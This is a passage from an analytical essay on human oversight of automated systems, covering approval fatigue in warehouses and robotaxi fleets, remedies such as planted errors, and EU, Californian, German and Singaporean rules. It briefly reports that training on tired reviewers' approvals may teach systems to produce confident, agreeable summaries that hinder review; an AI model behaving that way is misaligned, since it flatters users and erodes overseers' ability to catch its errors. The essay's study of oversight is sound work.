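Training may make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals to improve their systems. If a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible, citing evidence that users prefer AI models that agree with them. A similar loop could develop in warehouses. Plus One retrains its vision model on crew chiefs' answers, so a careless click could become a training example if nobody filters it out.

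Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, of which these would suit the night shift best:

- Breaks and rotation, so that nobody watches the same cells for a whole shift.
- Regular practice at the underlying work without AI.
- Planted errors, with a break or retraining for someone who misses them.
- Checks on whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.
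- Separate roles, so that the person who checks a decision doesn't benefit from approving it.
- An end to output targets that discourage careful checking.

A supervisor could alternate between the control desk and the floor every two hours. The person taking over at each change doesn't know what the cells have been doing, so a few minutes of overlap and a short list of open problems would help. The supervisor could also run one cell by hand for part of each week, and this practice should include diagnosing unusual faults.

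*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, argues that people are more likely to want to oversee well if their job is satisfying. The night supervisor might find the job more satisfying if the engineers explained what they had changed because of the calls.

Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from earlier research and added a few of their own, but did not test them together on people who oversee agents. They also acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge employees. A supervisor who knows the company times reviews can also leave each call open longer. The warehouse would do better to use such data to decide when people need a break or fewer cells, and to keep it out of pay decisions.

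Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it. The cells' record of exceptions should therefore include who set the confidence threshold, who allowed wrapped pallets and who gave one person twelve cells, as well as the supervisor's clicks. It should also group similar calls. If clear wrap causes 30 calls in a week, an engineer should fix the camera or the warehouse should change the pallets, because a person shouldn't have to keep making up for a known fault.

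One of three alternative views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is a good argument against waiting for people to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but argue against the view that these will solve the problem. People need attention and skill to use an explanation, they say, and no interface can make up for an exhausting shift. This is convincing, because a clearer screen would do little for a supervisor whose calls already wait five minutes.

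Finally, Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make systems worse. That is a sound reason to keep human oversight, but not to have people review every action. They also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and in Anthropic's experiment a classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than people did.

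### Objections and replies

Critics say meaningful human control is too vague to measure. Sterz and colleagues deliberately accept some vagueness, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of oversight. The study by George and colleagues shows how hard control is to measure. It relied partly on how much control drivers felt they had, and a driver can feel fully in control just before a crash.

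Parts of the requirement are easy to measure, though. A warehouse can test whether the stop button works, time how long supervisors take to answer, count the planted errors they catch and ask them to name the cell's known faults. These tests can't determine how much control is enough, so somebody has to choose a minimum standard for each test and justify it, as engineers do with other safety margins.

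A more serious worry is that human control may make a system less safe. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, argue that a person who has to approve a highly autonomous ship's decisions will either slow it down or approve them without real scrutiny. The connection may also be too poor for proper supervision, because bandwidth at sea is low and radio hardly works under water. They add that keeping people off ships protects them from a dangerous workplace. If tests show that an autonomous vessel is safe enough and its task raises no special ethical concerns, they would rely on testing and other rules instead of human control. For weapons, where they consider responsibility essential, they would rule out full autonomy.

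Much of this disagreement is about definitions. For Albrecht and colleagues, control is meaningful only if a person is close to the individual decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require this. They describe aircraft systems that automatically steer away from a collision. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally let the system act but can still override it. People exercise control here mainly by deciding in advance when the machine should act alone. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly argues that people can stay in control of traffic while drivers do less and less of the driving.

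This reply works only if the people who decide in advance have good evidence about how the machine behaves. If a machine is safer than a person in the situations its designers tested, requiring approval for every action could lead to deaths. In a situation nobody tested, the earlier decision provides little control, and a way to stop or call for help matters much more. The objection is also weaker for the depalletising cell than for a ship or a car, because stopping a cell rarely puts anyone in danger.

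Albrecht and colleagues cite Uber's crash in Tempe as an example of a responsibility gap, in which neither the operator nor the designers seem to have had enough control to be responsible. But investigators found fault with both the operator and Uber's own decisions, which suggests there was no such gap. Several people had some control, so they share responsibility, even though it is hard to divide.

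Some would therefore place responsibility with the organisation. A company decides how many cells each supervisor oversees, how long shifts last and which faults to repair. Calvert and colleagues allow a company to count as one of a system's controllers, because the system can respond to the company's goals. Sterz and colleagues accept that several people can share responsibility, and say their definition could be extended to groups.

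Tracing still requires at least one person who understands the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that its purpose is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who was responsible afterwards. Naming only the company isn't enough, because a company can pay compensation but can't notice a leaning stack of boxes. But if the company names only the night supervisor, it creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The company should therefore match each responsibility to the person who had the power to decide. The manager who doubled the number of cells would answer for the long waits, the engineer for the fault they failed to report, and the supervisor for answers they had the time and information to get right.

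## What laws and standards require of human oversight

Companies decide how many machines each supervisor oversees and what the supervisor may do, but lawmakers have begun to set conditions. We can compare each rule with the evidence by asking whether it requires anyone to measure the catch rate, limits each supervisor's workload and provides for a surge of calls.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

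The AI Act divides oversight between providers, which develop an AI system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

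- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

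The two articles deal well with two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, the power to change what the system does and enough knowledge to use that power. They do much less for the other two, attention and motives. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither article limits how many systems one person oversees or forbids a bonus for never stopping a system. "Necessary support" could be read to include breaks and a manageable workload, but no court has interpreted the phrase because the duty does not apply yet.

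Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment knew that the automatic checks were incomplete but still missed most of the hidden defects. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Even if a manual contains a warning, an inspector can hardly check whether a reviewer keeps it in mind while working. The paper also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

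The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two reviewers can still miss most errors. If each missed 86%, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, and their misses were independent, both would miss about 75%.

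### Which industrial and logistics systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In the European Commission's examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. A robot that patrols a heating plant and can only detect problems isn't high-risk either, because it cannot intervene. This classification is lenient, because if the staff rely on the robot and stop looking for leaks themselves, a leak that it misses could hurt someone.

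Managing workers is another listed use. *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes software that monitors workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or traits. A warehouse program that sends each robot's call to whichever worker has been answering fastest would probably qualify. Having a manager confirm each assignment would not by itself exempt the program. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

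The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment were already there. The Act's oversight duties may therefore cover the program that assigns a call to a worker, but not the warehouse robot or driverless taxi that placed it.

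The Omnibus also clarified what counts as a safety component. Software intended only for convenience, efficiency or automation does not gain a safety function just by being inside a machine. For example, a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person has a safety function, while a system that chooses where to grip a parcel does not. The gripping system could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

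The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers can keep selling a type and model that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. A company could therefore buy a new unit in 2030 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

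### The Machinery Regulation's supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). One of its rules covers "autonomous mobile machinery", such as driverless forklifts, which can travel and work without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance.

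Under the regulation's third annex, this function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and alert them to present or impending danger that requires them to step in. It may let the supervisor remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but nothing else. They may do so only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not run unless the supervisory function is active.

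This rule comes closer than Article 14 to giving a person what they need when a machine calls on them, because it specifies what the supervisor must be able to see and requires an alert. Uber's test car in Tempe alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. But the rule cannot ensure that anyone is looking at the screen. It also sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, and it does not cover the robot arm in a depalletising cell, because the arm stays in one place.

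The European Commission must restore the requirements that the Omnibus removed from machinery by writing them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. It must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by the law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of what these acts must reflect, which includes Article 14 but omits Article 26. In the earlier warehouse example, the supplier would have to make it possible for the night supervisor to learn that the camera misses clear plastic wrap, but the list does not require the warehouse to choose a competent supervisor and give them authority. General workplace safety law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train their workers. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

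### California's SB 1246

California already requires companies with driverless vehicles to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of an official's request. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), adds four main duties, which apply from 1 July 2028.

A company must immediately send a local incident technician when a vehicle is stuck and blocking traffic, or when an emergency official or dispatch centre asks for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the vehicle or have it towed. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has until July 2028 to set reasonable arrival times.

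If a system-wide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected vehicles are and what state they are in. The law defines a system-wide failure as one arising from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. San Francisco's blackout would probably qualify because the cars relied on the same confirmation rule and the same overloaded assistants, but a company could dispute this, since a power cut does not obviously fit the definition.

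Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle. The law defines a remote driver as someone who brakes, steers, accelerates or shifts gear in real time. A remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or a revised goal, may work anywhere and needs no licence under this law. Tesla's remote drivers must therefore meet the requirement, while Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can keep working from there. In its findings, the legislature goes further than the rule and declares that anyone providing "remote input" to a moving vehicle must be in the country, because of the risk of delay.

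Delay matters more to someone who is steering than to an assistant, which is a good reason to treat the two jobs differently. But the wrong answer in Austin came from an assistant in Michigan. A location rule would not have prevented it, and SB 1246 contains no test of whether assistants answer correctly.

The fourth duty, which deals with surges, requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider network failure prevents it. Of these rules, this one comes closest to applying the lesson of the blackout. But each company estimates its own peak, and a company that had not foreseen a blackout would have planned for too few sessions.

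Earlier versions of the bill instead set a staffing ratio, which was at first one remote worker for every three vehicles. Amendments described by the California Legislature changed it to one for every five, and the final law has no ratio. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, wanted to end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles, according to his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?*. The Reason Foundation had objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio does not account for how often vehicles call for help.

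Queueing theory supports the objection for ordinary days. At a ratio of one person to five cars, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 600 people instead of the 70 or so that Waymo had on duty, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. But in a surge where every car sent one ten-second request at the same moment, 600 people could clear them all in 50 seconds, while 70 would need about seven minutes. A duty to respond immediately is the better rule in principle because it concerns the result, but only if somebody checks the waiting times.

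The law's reporting duties may not be enough for that. Companies must send the state quarterly records of technicians' response times and of their responses to crashes, obstructions and fleet-wide failures. The state will publish summaries for each company. The law does not expressly require them to report how often cars call remote assistants, how long those calls wait or how many answers are wrong. The call rates that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey could therefore stay secret.

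### When the penalties apply

Cities and counties can sue for up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, so a car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes would not lead to this penalty if nobody made the request in the first ten. Dispatchers should therefore request a technician at once, even if they expect the car to move by itself. Failing to send a technician carries a separate penalty of up to $5,000, and courts may consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

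An officer cannot get in and drive a car without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab, so remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off. If that fails, the company must send a technician or a tow truck. Infobae reports that Waymo and Zoox have said they will comply with the law.

### Federal, Texan and German approaches

In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, asked operators to find a way to keep driverless vehicles from interfering with emergency crews. It had identified a clear pattern of such interference, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). The request creates no new legal duty, so binding requirements come mainly from state rules. New regulations in Texas require licensing and emergency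 response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, regulates how driverless vehicles call on people. It requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas, but the supervisor need not watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a safe condition, propose possible manoeuvres and supply the data needed to judge them. The supervisor then decides whether to allow a manoeuvre. The vehicle must alert the supervisor early enough for them to respond, and must not follow an instruction that would endanger people.

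The German act gives supervisors time and information before they decide, which SB 1246 does not guarantee to Waymo's assistants. The vehicle's duty to refuse dangerous instructions, like the companies' assurances to Markey, depends on the vehicle recognising the danger. The act also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. A fleet that stopped safely in a blackout and waited for its supervisors could comply with the act and still block the streets.

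### Guidance for software agents

Most coding agents and personal assistants fall outside all these rules, though the AI Act would cover one used for a listed purpose such as evaluating workers. The most detailed international guidance comes from the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, the last of which is human oversight.

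According to the report, people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends checkpoints matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review of actions, and AI-assisted oversight. It cites a Singaporean framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

Another principle requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Being able to reverse the work makes missed errors less harmful. If a reviewer catches only one bad deletion in seven, the other six do much less damage when the company can restore yesterday's files.

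This approach fits the evidence on approval fatigue better than a prompt for every command. The report is less convincing on when to relax the checks. It suggests that developers use performance data to decide when an agent has shown it is reliable enough for more autonomy. But if reviewers approve nearly everything, a log of approved actions is poor evidence of reliability, and an agent could gain autonomy without anyone having checked its work. Developers would need to verify a random sample of actions independently before relaxing the checks.

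### How the rules compare with the evidence

| Rule | Applies from | Measures the catch rate? | Limits workload? | Prepares for surges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No, but requires "necessary support" | No |
| Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | January 2027 | No | No | No |
| SB 1246 | July 2028 | No | Indirectly, by requiring immediate responses | Yes, using the company's own estimate |
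| German Road Traffic Act | 2021 | No | No | No, though vehicles must stop safely |
| Singapore Consensus | Not binding | No | Indirectly, through fewer approvals | No |

None of these laws and standards requires anyone to find out how many errors the overseer catches. Nobody has to show that the person beside a stop button would press it in time, although the manufacturer has to show that the button works.

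### Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and rarely improve decisions in the way lawmakers expect. He concludes that the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend an algorithm it should never have adopted by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and that official can take the blame when something goes wrong.

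Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. The draft guidelines on employment also weaken the charge that oversight legitimises risky tools, since adding a human does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class. This improves on laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions, which an organisation can escape by having a person sign off. Still, a provider can meet every requirement on paper and sell a system whose overseers miss almost all of its errors.

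Green's evidence also concerns judgements about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer may never learn the right answer. A warehouse worker, by contrast, can see that a box is crushed, so Green's critique applies less to requests for physical work than to approval prompts, where reviewers often miss as many problems as he would predict. Still, people reviewing approval prompts stopped six dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier had allowed, so removing human review would have let those commands through.

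Others value oversight for reasons that a catch rate does not measure. Someone who is denied a benefit may want a person who will listen and can be held to account, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good reason to keep a human in some decisions, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the human makes the system safe. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to specify the human's role, which would help because each role needs a different test.

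Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For a private warehouse or taxi fleet, a regulator could take the public's place.

Such a duty would be practical for errors that testers can plant safely. A reviewer who catches five planted errors in a row very probably has a catch rate above 50%. Showing a rate above 95% with the same confidence takes 59 in a row, which is a lot for one reviewer but manageable for a team. The regulator should choose the errors, since a company would be tempted to plant obvious ones, and should run the test late in a shift at the normal workload. Fleet operators could also rehearse a surge by sending their assistants many simulated requests at once.

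The main objection is the burden on companies, especially small ones, and recent European policy has moved in companies' favour. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and weakened a separate training requirement, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring proof only where a company relies on a person to prevent serious harm. A company that didn't want to run the tests could still use the system, but would have to make it safe without relying on the reviewer.
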